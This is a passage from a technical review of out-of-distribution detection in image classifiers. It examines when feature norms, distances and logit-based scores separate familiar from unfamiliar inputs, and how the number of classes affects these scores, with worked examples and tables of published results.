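Morteza and Li obtained a similar result for GEM. They give each class a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in every direction, place the class means at right angles to one another at distance $r$ from the origin, and centre the OOD inputs on the origin. Let $D$ be the average of $e^{S_{\text{GEM}}}$ over ID inputs minus its average over OOD inputs. They prove that

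$$D = A_0 - A_r + (K-1)\left(A_{\sqrt2\, r} - A_r\right),$$

where $A_\gamma$ is the average contribution of a class mean at distance $\gamma$ from the centre of the inputs. Since $A_\gamma$ falls with distance, the last bracket is negative, so every additional class makes $D$ smaller.

For these Gaussian clouds, $A_\gamma$ is proportional to $e^{-\gamma^2/4}$. With $r = 4$, $D/A_0$ is 0.96 for two classes, 0.82 for ten and −0.80 for a hundred. The negative value means OOD inputs have the higher average density, because they sit in the middle of a hundred overlapping clouds.

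In their simulations with 512 features and $r = 10$, FPR95 also rose as the number of classes went from 10 to 100. At that distance, however, the formula predicts almost no change in $D$, since even a hundred times $e^{-25}$ is negligible. The nearest-mean distance offers a better explanation. An OOD input varies randomly around the origin, and with more class means around it, it is more likely to land closer to one of them. ID inputs have an average squared distance of 512 to their own mean. The other figures below are approximate calculations for the same set-up, with two classes added:

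| Classes | Average squared distance of OOD inputs | AUROC, distance | AUROC, norm | AUROC, equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 601 | 0.97 | 0.98 | Above 0.99 |
| 10 | 581 | 0.93 | 0.98 | Above 0.99 |
| 100 | 562 | 0.87 | 0.98 | Above 0.99 |

The norm term clearly helps here, most of all with a hundred classes. The directions outside the span of the class means contain only random variation, which adds noise to the distance. Adding the squared norm cancels that variation and leaves the difference along the class means.

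The same cancellation can hurt detection when the OOD features lie elsewhere. Suppose there are two classes and the centre of the OOD cloud is shifted by 20 from one class mean along an unused direction. Distance alone then detects almost every OOD input, but the equal-weight sum has an AUROC of 0.5. The norm alone ranks nearly all OOD inputs above the ID ones. Both cases have two classes, so whether the norm term helps depends on where the OOD features fall and can't be determined from class count alone.

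The *Supplementary materials for ENCORE*, an energy-based detector that computes its logits from cosines, contain a related calculation for energy. Let $\kappa$ be the logit of an ID input that points in the same direction as its class's weight vector. An OOD input at right angles to every weight vector has logits of zero, so its energy score is $\log K$, and the gap between the two inputs' scores is roughly $\kappa - \log K$. With $\kappa = 10$, the gap is 9.3 for two classes and about 3.1 for a thousand.

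More classes narrow the gap when logit size is fixed but widen it when confidence is fixed, because a thousand-class network needs larger logits to be equally confident. If both networks give the ID input a probability of 99%, the same idealised geometry yields a gap of 1.6 for two classes and 4.6 for a thousand.

### Where unfamiliar features fall

One hypothesis is that OOD features lie at right angles to the class means. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) tested this by tracking the cosine between each ID class mean and the average OOD feature vector. In a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, these cosines became small during training, with either CIFAR-100 images or house numbers as the OOD data.

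We can infer little about individual OOD inputs from an average that is at right angles to the class means, especially with two classes. If half of the OOD inputs look strongly like cats and half strongly like dogs, their average lies at the midpoint of the class axis, even though the classifier is confident about every one. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical result applies to the OOD mean, not to each OOD input. *BootOOD* criticises detectors of this kind for relying on a strong assumption about the angles between ID and OOD features.

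Even if OOD features do lie off the class axis, the norm helps only if they are also short. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, give a theoretical reason why they might be. They study networks that learn one task after another, and define a class as OOD if its average feature vector is at right angles to the class-mean subspace. Late in training, the weight updates affect only that subspace. What remains outside it shrinks through weight decay, and after $t$ further steps the average OOD vector has been multiplied by

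$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. In the limit, the average OOD feature vector is zero, which favours a norm term.

Training may end far from the limit. In one of their set-ups, a ResNet was trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes at a time, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$. Two hundred passes through 5,000 images in batches of 64 take about 15,800 steps. Even if the formula applied from the first step, the off-subspace part would shrink by only 15% over those steps.

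Direct measurements suggest the opposite. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, trained ResNet-50 networks on eight specialised datasets, such as satellite images and tissue samples, and measured the part of each feature vector outside the main class directions. This part was larger on average for OOD inputs than for ID inputs in 38 of 40 train-and-test splits. One dataset, of yoga poses, had only four training classes, but none had two.

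So the off-axis part tends to give the norm the wrong sign, while a weak response along the class directions gives it the right one. With two classes, the norm ranks a typical OOD input below a typical ID input only if

$$c_{\text{ID}}^2 - c_{\text{OOD}}^2 > \|r_{\text{OOD}}\|_2^2 - \|r_{\text{ID}}\|_2^2.$$

If ID inputs have $c = 4$ and almost no off-axis part, their squared norm is about 16. An OOD input with $c = 1$ and an off-axis length of 3 has a squared norm of 10, so its smaller norm identifies it as OOD. With an off-axis length of 5, its squared norm is 26, and it would be mistaken for an ID input based on its norm.

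### The case for and against a norm term

With two classes, the main argument against a norm term is that the logits already contain the useful part of the norm. If a detector already uses $|c|$, the norm can add only $\|r\|_2$, the size of the off-axis activity. Treating a large $\|r\|_2$ as evidence that an input is ID makes sense only if ID inputs have more off-axis activity than OOD inputs, contrary to what Yang, Kar and colleagues measured with four or more classes.

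Off-axis variation can also be much larger than the confidence part. If the class means have length 4 and the features have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of 512 directions, the off-axis part makes up about 89% of an ID input's squared norm.

The case for adding a norm or logit term is strongest when the distance score ignores length, because the score alone then can't tell the weak point (0.5, 0, 0) from an ID point at (4, 0, 0). A norm term also helps when the unused directions contain only noise, as in Morteza and Li's set-up, or when OOD images are so plain that they activate few neurons. Familiar images might have more off-axis activity than unfamiliar ones in a two-class network that responds to many details irrelevant to its labels, as Park and colleagues' network with random labels had to.

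With many classes, the norm can help distinguish a hesitant prediction from a weak response. Suppose the familiar bird from earlier, which gets a low MSP because it resembles more than one species, has features halfway between two class means. With only two classes, the means are opposite and their midpoint has length zero, so the bird looks the same as an image that produces a weak response. With a hundred classes, the midpoint of two means is still about 70% as long as the means, so the norm can help a detector accept the bird. This may be part of why Liu and Qin gained about four points of AUROC by adding the norm on ImageNet.

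The same property makes detection worse when an unfamiliar image combines features of several known classes. The image's feature vector can be long without pointing clearly toward any one class, like (4, 5, 0) in the three-class example. Many of the NINCO images with long feature vectors could be of this kind, although Müller and Hein's measurements don't show which directions those vectors pointed in.

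In either kind of task, a detector can avoid giving both parts of the norm the same sign. The NECO score of Ben Ammar and colleagues divides the length of the feature vector inside the main ID directions by its full length:

$$S_{\text{NECO}}(x) = \frac{\|Pz\|_2}{\|z\|_2},$$

where $P$ projects onto those directions. If $P$ keeps only the class axis of a two-class task, the score is $|c|/\|z\|_2$. For the three inputs in the two-class example, it gives 0.99 to the ID point, 0.62 to the off-axis OOD point and 1 to the weak OOD point. The ratio detects off-axis activity but misses a weak response that points in a familiar direction.

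For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the maximum logit. In the example, multiplying by $|c|$ changes the scores to 3.97, 2.50 and 0.50, which separates the ID point from both OOD points. On ImageNet, the product gave a ViT-B/16 an average FPR95 of 27.5%, compared with 33.1% for the maximum logit alone.

Penalising activity outside the main directions doesn't always help. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO had a higher AUROC than the maximum logit on house numbers (0.886 against 0.772) but a lower one on CIFAR-10 images (0.703 against 0.754). *Don't Collapse Your Features* also found that forcing the features of each class closer together harmed detection, so training a network to fit the ideal geometry may not make these scores work better.

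When the two weight vectors are opposite, the split that Yang and colleagues use in CORE becomes exact. The energy depends only on $c$, and $r$ is the remainder. CORE scores only the direction of $r$, so it can flag unusual off-axis activity without assuming that OOD inputs have more of it.

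## When the features do not contain the difference

A norm or a distance can detect an unfamiliar input only if the input's feature vector differs from those of familiar inputs. If a network maps a dog and a truck to the same vector, they have the same norm, the same distance to every class mean and the same logits, so no weighting of these scores can separate them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this limitation undermines the whole approach. Training a network only to tell cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes dogs from both.

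### Missing features and swamped features

Li and colleagues trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and showed it dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks. They also trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. With dogs as the OOD class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

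They attribute the second result to an overlap between dog and cat features, which they show in a plot of the two directions with the most variation. The plot can't rule out a difference in one of the other 510 directions. The poor Mahalanobis score can't rule one out either, because the distance may give the useful direction too little weight.

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues tested these two explanations separately. For two ResNets and two vision transformers, they trained a linear classifier, which they call the Oracle, to separate ID from OOD feature vectors, and tested it on new vectors. Because the Oracle is trained on OOD examples, which ordinary detectors don't have, they treat its AUROC as the best any feature-based detector could achieve. Even the Oracle couldn't cleanly separate the hardest set, ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes from ImageNet-21K that don't overlap with the thousand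 ID classes.

A linear classifier's AUROC isn't a strict upper limit on how well the features can separate ID from OOD inputs, though. Suppose two equal-sized ID classes lie at (4, 0) and (−4, 0) and all OOD inputs lie at the origin. A linear score that ranks one class above the OOD inputs ranks the other below them, so a linear classifier has an AUROC of 0.5. The feature norm separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly, because it is 4 for both classes and 0 for the OOD inputs.

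Li and colleagues then used OOD data to improve the Mahalanobis distance. They found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever worked best, and computed the distance from those alone. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. In the vision transformers it closed nearly the whole gap to the Oracle, so most of the avoidable error there came from irrelevant directions obscuring the useful ones.

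The useful directions differed between OOD sets. In the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection of textures and iNaturalist plants much worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance, whose directions come from ID data, gave the transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD. Adding the softmax confidence to the Mahalanobis score helped some models on textures but had no clear advantage on the other two sets.

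Fitting the ID features more closely doesn't solve this either. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the Mahalanobis covariance for a ResNet-50 with the identity matrix, the fit to the ID features got worse, but AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

These results show that no single choice of directions suits every OOD set. ID data alone can still improve a distance, as it does in Mahalanobis++. Larger models also have less irreducible error. Li and colleagues estimated it at just over 5% on ImageNet-OOD for the largest model they tested, a DINOv2 transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. That corresponds to an Oracle AUROC of nearly 0.95, so the features contain most of the difference. The softmax confidence of the same model still had an FPR95 of 56%.

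### Training on a single kind of image

The objection should apply most strongly when all the training images look alike. Yang, Kar and colleagues studied eight such datasets in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. If every training image is a tissue slide, the features that identify it as a tissue slide do not help predict its class. The classification loss therefore does not favor keeping those features, and weight decay tends to remove them.

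They illustrate this with a linear model of a two-class task. Let the input be $x = y\,a + s$, where $y$ is the label, 1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is noise unrelated to the label. The network computes features $z = Ax$, and training penalizes large entries in $A$. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ raises the penalty without helping to predict $y$, so the best $A$ has no such part. If an OOD input differs from an ID input by a shift $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$, then $A\delta = 0$ and the two have identical features.

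*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that if training compresses a real network's features as far as the labels allow, the features carry no information about the visual domain. But the proof covers only information measured over the training images, which all come from one domain, so it doesn't determine how the network will respond to images from another.

The theorem in the 2026 study concerns nearest-neighbour distances. It assumes that OOD vectors differ from ID vectors by only a small amount $\varepsilon$ along the main class directions, and that neither group extends far outside them, with an average squared length there of at most $\tau^2$. It concludes that the two groups' distances differ by at most about

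$$\varepsilon + 4\tau^2,$$

measured as the average shift needed to turn one distribution of distances into the other. In plain words, if OOD features land where ID features land, their distances to the training data will be similar too.

The stated bound is too tight. Suppose the ID vectors are at their class means, and each OOD vector is 0.1 away from a mean in an unused direction. The distances then differ by 0.1, but the bound allows only 0.04. The proof mixes squared and unsquared distances, and a bound proportional to $\tau$ would avoid the problem. More importantly, a small difference can be enough for detection. In this example, every OOD input is further away than every ID input, so the AUROC is 1.

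Yang, Kar and colleagues used effective rank, roughly the number of directions that hold most of the variation, to measure how far the features had collapsed. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, with OOD images from other visual domains such as digits, scenes and chest X-rays. In this study, FPR95 is the share of *ID* inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, the reverse of the earlier definition.

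| Training images | Classes | Effective rank | Energy | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, teacher-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 79.2% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Fashion products | 7 | 6.2 | 15.8% | 14.9% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 70.7% | 13.3% | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 50.1% | 31.4% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 35.0% | 31.8% | 14.5% | 17.9% |
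| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 34.1% | 33.9% | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 70.6% | 60.4% | 46.5% | 33.9% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 62.9% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 35.2% |

In six of the eight datasets the effective rank is close to the number of classes, as the theory predicts. Waste and rocks are the exceptions, because images within each class vary a lot. But collapse doesn't predict where the Mahalanobis distance fails. The distance worked best on kidney tissue, where the features had collapsed, and second worst on rocks, where they had collapsed least. The two datasets where it worked worst, food and rocks, were also the two on which the classifier was least accurate, at 53% and 67%.

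Kidney tissue is the clearest case of a score failing even though the features contain the difference. Energy rejected 79.2% of ID kidney images, while the Mahalanobis distance rejected only 3.7% using the same feature vectors. The foreign images must have produced small deviations in directions that do not affect the output. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies these deviations because ID features hardly vary in those directions.

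### How much a teacher recovers

The last column comes from teacher-guided training, which Yang, Kar and colleagues propose as a remedy. The teacher is a frozen DINOv2 model, pretrained on many kinds of images. For each training image, the method takes the teacher's feature vector and removes the directions that separate the class means. The remainder describes things like style, texture and imaging method. The classifier learns its labels as usual, while a small extra network learns to predict the direction of this remainder from the classifier's features. After training, the developer discards the teacher and the extra network.

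Averaged over the eight datasets, the Mahalanobis FPR95 fell from 22.5% to 15.6%, and the nearest-neighbour FPR95 fell from 35.0% to 22.7%. The teacher's features reached 1.1% with Mahalanobis, so the training closed about a third of the gap to the teacher on that measure. The summary table in *Beyond the Class Subspace* shows a larger Mahalanobis drop, from 25.6% to 13.9%, which doesn't match the study's results for the individual datasets.

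A higher effective rank didn't always help. On yoga poses, it rose from 4.5 to 47.0, but the Mahalanobis FPR95 got slightly worse. On fashion products, the training raised the energy score's FPR95 from 15.8% to 53.7%.

The harder test uses classes withheld from the same dataset, such as an unfamiliar type of tissue. Teacher-guided training lowered the average Mahalanobis FPR95 from 68.4% to 63.2%. The teacher alone did worse, at 81.2%. Its features easily distinguish a tissue slide from a satellite image, but they do not easily distinguish one tissue type from another. Yang, Kar and colleagues call this problem "largely unsolved".

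### Keeping more of what the network computes

Since the frozen teacher detects foreign images so well, a detector could use it directly. *Domain Feature Collapse* proposes a two-stage detector that rejects images whose DINOv2 features are far from those of the training images, then applies an ordinary score to the classifier's features for the rest. The first stage handles foreign images but leaves unfamiliar classes from the same domain to the ordinary score. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on the narrow dataset loses much of the frozen model's advantage on foreign images. A fine-tuned DINOv2 had an average Mahalanobis FPR95 of more than 22% on them, compared with 1.1% for the frozen one.

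Pretraining can also make a benchmark easier by exposing the model to data that is supposed to be new to it. Li and colleagues point out that some of the strongest models had trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images.

Another option is to use earlier layers, which keep details that the final layer discards. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) reports that early layers of a medical image-and-text model worked best on tissue slides. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), earlier layers were better for textures and corrupted images, but the final layer was best for NINCO. Adding earlier layers substantially improved nearest-neighbour detection but did not help relative Mahalanobis. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that no single earlier layer gave more than small,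 inconsistent gains over the last one, though combining several helped CLIP models.

Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, combine the last three stages of a convolutional network. At each stage they average every channel over the image, divide the resulting vector by its length and find its largest cosine with any class mean. The score is the average of the three cosines, so it discards the norm at every stage. These are AUROCs for a ResNet-18:

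| ID data | OOD data | Maximum softmax probability | Prototype Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.936 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.888 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.729 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.756 | 0.745 |

The extra layers improve detection a great deal when the images look different, but slightly worsen it when only the objects differ. This is consistent with earlier layers supplying information about texture and style but not about new object categories.

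Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, in *Catalyst* (2026), recover information that a convolutional network loses when it averages each channel over the image. A channel with activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and one with (4, 0, 0, 0) both average 1, but their maximums are 1 and 4. *Catalyst* takes one statistic $f_i(x)$ from each channel, either the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum, clips it at a threshold $c$ and adds up the results:

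$$\gamma(x) = \sum_i \min(f_i(x),\, c).$$

It then multiplies an existing score, such as energy, by $\gamma(x)$. When the statistic is the channel mean, $\gamma$ is a clipped L1 norm of the ordinary feature vector. Comparing the three statistics therefore shows how much of the gain requires information lost in averaging. The table gives average FPR95.

| Network, ID data | Energy | With mean | With standard deviation | With maximum |
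|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 70.2% | 52.9% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 57.5% | 28.4% | 29.8% | 29.9% |

The lost statistics add a lot beyond the norm on CIFAR-10, but the norm does slightly better than they do on ImageNet. When Hassan and colleagues combined $\gamma$ with a nearest-neighbour score on ImageNet, the mean had a clearer advantage. It lowered FPR95 from 64.1% to 31.1%, while the maximum lowered it to 39.6%. So the ImageNet features already contained the useful information, but the original scores underweighted it.

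*Catalyst* also has the usual weakness of a norm term. The theorem in its supplement assumes that $\gamma$ is larger on average for ID inputs, which may not hold for images like those in NINCO. Hassan and colleagues found only marginal gains over a strong earlier method when they tested CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

### A probe to tell the two failures apart

If a detector performs poorly, a developer with some OOD examples can check whether the features or the score are to blame. The check adapts the Oracle experiment:

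1. Collect feature vectors from OOD images and from ID images that the classifier didn't train on.
2. Set aside part of each group for testing.
3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to separate the remaining ID and OOD vectors.
4. Measure the probe's AUROC on the vectors set aside, and compare it with the detector's AUROC on the same vectors.

Suppose the detector scores 0.60. If the probe also scores about 0.60, reweighting the norm probably won't help, and the developer needs different features. If the probe scores 0.95, the features contain the difference but the detector uses them badly.

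In that case, the AUROC of the norm alone shows whether the norm term has the right sign. The developer can also train one probe on normalised features and another on normalised features plus the norm. If the second probe does clearly better, the norm adds information that isn't in the features' direction.

The test vectors are essential because, with 2,048 features, a linear probe can usually separate 2,000 training vectors perfectly even if their labels are random. A small nonlinear probe is also worth trying, since a linear one can miss OOD inputs that lie between the classes. A low score from only a few dozen OOD images is weak evidence that the features lack the difference, because the probe may have had too little data.

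A high score applies only to the kind of OOD input in the test. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "unseen" class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the third class but failed to do so for many hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. A developer can check a probe for this weakness by leaving whole OOD classes out of its training data and measuring its AUROC on them.

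## Experiments that vary the number of classes

With two classes, the logits already contain the part of the norm that lies along the class axis. A separate norm term should therefore add little in a two-class task, or even do harm, and should help more with many classes. A direct test would run the same norm, distance and combined scores on both kinds of task. The studies below provide only indirect evidence, because some vary the number of classes without isolating the norm, and others isolate the norm but have no two-class task.

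The claim is about how much the norm term adds, not how well detection works overall. Suppose a distance score has an AUROC of 0.90 with two classes and 0.75 with a hundred. This drop doesn't test the claim. If adding the norm changes the two figures to 0.88 and 0.79, it hurts with two classes and helps with a hundred, so the claim is right. If it changes them to 0.92 and 0.77, the norm helps equally in both tasks and the claim is wrong. Most experiments on class count measure only the drop.

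### More classes and softmax confidence

Huang and Li (2021) found in *MOS* that out-of-distribution detection worsened as the number of classes grew. They picked between 50 and 1,000 ImageNet classes at random, took 700 training images of each, and used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect images of plants, scenes and textures. The average FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

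In this design the training set also grows, from 35,000 images to 700,000, so Huang and Li ran a second version that keeps the total at 35,000, which leaves only 35 images per class when there are 1,000 classes. Both versions start from 50 classes with 700 images each. On the iNaturalist plants, FPR95 rose by 42.3 points in the first version and 56.7 in the second. The shortage of examples per class therefore explains roughly 14 of the 56.7 points, and the other 42 come from the extra classes and whatever changes with them. As classes are added, accuracy probably falls, more classes look alike, and the ID images become more varied.

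Huang and Li's own method can keep FPR95 lower even with many classes. It divides the 1,000 classes into groups and gives each group its own softmax, with an extra output for "others". An image counts as OOD if every group assigns it to "others" with high probability. With eight groups based on meaning, such as animals and plants, the average FPR95 was 40.0%, compared with 77.0% for MSP and 71.0% for energy. With 789 groups it was 81.4%. Since the images and the 1,000 classes were the same throughout, much of the high FPR95 comes from how softmax divides probability among many classes. Grouping only partly removes the effect of class count. On Places scenes, with the total number of training images fixed, going from 50 to 1,000 classes raised FPR95 by 38.7 points for the grouped method and by 73.5 points for MSP (from 14.5% to 88.0%).

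Neither score has a separate norm term, and the experiment may not have changed the norms. Huang and Li started from a network pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and, in their main set-up, retrained only its output layer. If they did the same when varying the number of classes, each image had the same feature vector, and so the same norm, in every run. The results would then show how the number of classes affects the output layer, but not how training on more classes shapes features.

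### Coarse and fine labels for the same images

*A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), a study of how label errors affect OOD detection, includes networks trained on CIFAR-100 with either the usual 100 labels or 20 broader ones, which changes the number of classes but not the images. With correct labels, the best-case AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 0.801 for both label sets. The best-case AUROC of a score based on correlations between activations was 0.821 with the broad labels and 0.829 with the fine ones. The fivefold difference in class count had almost no effect on these best-case results, although typical runs could differ more.

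Label errors changed the results. Under three kinds of label noise, the Mahalanobis score stayed between 0.789 and 0.828 with the broad labels but fell to between 0.735 and 0.750 with the fine ones. People also mix up fine labels more easily, so a many-class dataset may contain more errors than a two-class dataset built from the same images. Differences in label quality could therefore look like an effect of class count.

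Coarse labels reduced detection performance far more in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024), where the OOD images showed new dog breeds. When the training labels merged the known breeds, every detector's AUROC for the new breeds fell to around 0.5. When each known breed had its own label, the network learned features that differ between breeds, and the detectors could distinguish new breeds from known ones. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, most of the new breeds were in the gaps between the known ones.

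The two results are compatible if detection depends on the labels being at least as fine as the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on coarse labels may miss an unfamiliar breed and still respond differently to a photograph of a house number. Two-class labels are often coarse, so if a norm term misses a new breed in a dog-or-cat classifier, the cause may be the features rather than the norm.

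### Rankings from ten to two hundred classes

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared about twenty scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (200 classes) and SuperCIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader labels. They trained a convolutional VGG-13 from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. Several of the scores contain the norm, but none is the norm alone.

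They ranked the scores on each training set and tested which differences were statistically significant. In the VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit, which both grow with the norm, became less dominant as the number of classes grew and the OOD images became more distant. With 200 classes, the cosine to the class weight vectors, which ignores the norm, was repeatedly among the best scores. These results are the opposite of what the claim predicts.

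The vision transformer showed the opposite pattern. GradNorm, a score that includes the feature norm, improved as the number of classes grew, while a reconstruction error computed on features divided by their length did comparatively better with fewer classes. The two networks differed in architecture, pretraining and training method, so any of these could be responsible.

GradNorm measures how strongly the output layer's weights would have to change to make the prediction more uniform. In its usual form it is a product of the L1 norm and a confidence term:

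$$S_{\text{GN}}(x) = \|z\|_1 \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|p_k - \frac{1}{K}\right|.$$

If the classifier splits its probability evenly among $m$ of the $K$ classes, the sum equals $2(1 - m/K)$. With 200 classes, the sum is 1.99 for a certain prediction and 1.98 for an even split between two classes, so uncertainty between two similar species hardly lowers the score. With two classes, an even split reduces the sum from 1 to 0, and GradNorm rates the image as unfamiliar as possible whatever its norm. When the classifier is uncertain among only a few classes, the score therefore depends more on the norm as the total number of classes grows.

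This could explain why GradNorm improved, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest another reason, that a larger set of labels produces tighter and more curved decision regions. Varying the two factors separately would help decide between the explanations. Vision transformers usually end in layer normalisation, so the L1 norm in GradNorm may mostly reflect how evenly activity is spread over the features.

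Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier infer that feature norms separate ID from OOD images in the VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, because energy and the maximum logit performed similarly there. They suspect that OOD images with unusually long feature vectors do more harm in the network trained on SuperCIFAR-100. Measuring the norms would settle whether they help. The similar performance is weak evidence, because both scores grow with the norm.

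Comparing CIFAR-100 with SuperCIFAR-100 is similar to a relabelling experiment. The best score did better with the fine labels on all eight OOD sets, but this is hard to interpret because the measure, AUGRC (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve), also depends on the classifier's accuracy. AUGRC is the share of all inputs that are both OOD and accepted, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. If a fraction $\pi$ of the inputs is OOD, a perfect detector gets $\pi^2/2$. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier leave out ID images that the classifier labels wrongly, so $\pi$ is higher for a less accurate classifier. With 10,000 OOD images, a perfect detector gets 0.139 if 9,000 ID images remain and 0.195 if 6,000 remain.

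The ID test images also differ. In the feature space of a separate image model, the SuperCIFAR-100 test images were more than twenty times as far from their training images as the CIFAR-100 test images were from theirs. The rankings within each training set are still informative, but differences in AUGRC between training sets can't be attributed to the labels.

The geometry of the VGG-13 also did not change steadily with class count. The measured misalignment between its class means and weight vectors was 0.032 with 10 classes, 0.128 with 100 and 0.032 with 200. The argument that logits make a norm term redundant depends on the two being aligned, so it may fit a 200-class network better than a 100-class one.

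### How much the norm adds at each class count

In their support-vector fusion study, Zhu and He test the norm, an angle and their combination with two different numbers of classes. The angle is the $\gamma$ of their fusion method, and the norm is the norm of the first fully connected layer's output. The table gives each score's AUROC averaged over resized TinyImageNet, resized LSUN and the scene dataset iSUN.

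| ID data | Classes | Norm alone | Angle alone | Angle and norm | All four measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.960 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| SVHN | 10 | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.779 | 0.934 | 0.972 | 0.995 |

The norm alone performed much worse with 100 classes than with 10, as its average FPR95 rose from 20.2% on CIFAR-10 to 88.7% on CIFAR-100. But adding it to the angle still cut FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 34.8% to 12.1%, so its decline when used alone doesn't show that a norm term is less useful with many classes.

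Whether the norm became more useful with more classes depends on how one measures the gain. Adding the norm raised the AUROC by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.7 points on CIFAR-100, so the absolute gain was larger with more classes. But the angle alone had left only 2.5 points to gain on CIFAR-10, so the norm closed 99% of the remaining gap to a perfect score with 10 classes, compared with 57% with 100. An easy two-class task would also leave little room for improvement.

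Zhu and He attribute the weaker single measurements to the network's difficulty in extracting features for many categories. Classification accuracy did fall, from 92.7% on CIFAR-10 to 74.0% on CIFAR-100, and the two networks used different loss settings. The support vector machine's OOD training images also came from one of the three test sets, and part of its gain comes from its curved boundary.

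Results from other studies can extend the range of class counts, though they use different networks, scores and OOD images:

| Classes | ID data | Study and score without the norm | AUROC without norm | AUROC with norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One class of CIFAR-10 | Tack and colleagues, cosine to nearest training image | 0.901 | 0.933 |
| 10 | CIFAR-10 | Liu and Qin, alignment with class weights | 0.905 | 0.905 |
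| 10 | CIFAR-10 | Zhu and He, projection angle | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| 100 | CIFAR-100 | Zhang and Xiang, cosine to class weights | 0.818 | 0.823 |
| 100 | CIFAR-100 | Zhu and He, projection angle | 0.934 | 0.972 |
| 1,000 | ImageNet-1K | Liu and Qin, alignment with class weights | 0.844 | 0.886 |

Liu and Qin's two rows fit the claim, since the norm added nothing with ten classes and about four points with a thousand. The top row doesn't, because the norm added about three points with a single class. However, that network learned to tell individual images apart, so it had far more to distinguish than one class. The table has no two-class results, and among studies with the same number of classes, the gain varies about as much as it does across the whole table.

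### Two classes against three in brain signals

*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison that includes a two-class task. The researchers worked with brain-computer interfaces, which translate electrical activity recorded on the scalp into commands. Each of their three datasets has four classes, which are rest or real or imagined movements, such as moving the left hand or the feet. They trained a separate network for each person on three of the classes and treated the fourth as OOD. They then repeated the experiment with two training classes.

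They tested seven scores: energy, nearest-neighbour, MSP, two based on class densities or class centres, and two that average several predictions. None has a separate norm term, but the energy score depends on the norm through the logits, while their nearest-neighbour score first divides each feature vector by its length.

With seven scores and three datasets, there were 21 comparisons between two and three classes. Four were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests:

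| Dataset | Significant differences | Better with |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined movements, 9 people | None | – |
| Executed movements, 12 people | Energy | Two classes |
| Imagined hand movements, 62 people | Energy, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensemble | Three classes |

The energy score performed better with two classes in one dataset and with three in another. The nearest-neighbour score differed in the same direction in both datasets, but not significantly after correction. We would expect the two scores to respond differently if the number of classes acted mainly through the feature norm. The p-values overstate the evidence for all of these differences, because the test treated several results from the same person as independent.

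Leaving out a class reduces the class count, but it also removes a third of the training examples and makes the classification task easier or harder, depending on which movement is left out. In the largest dataset, classification performance had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the AUROC of energy and 0.62 with that of the nearest-neighbour score. An apparent effect of class count could therefore come from a change in how well the network separates its known classes.

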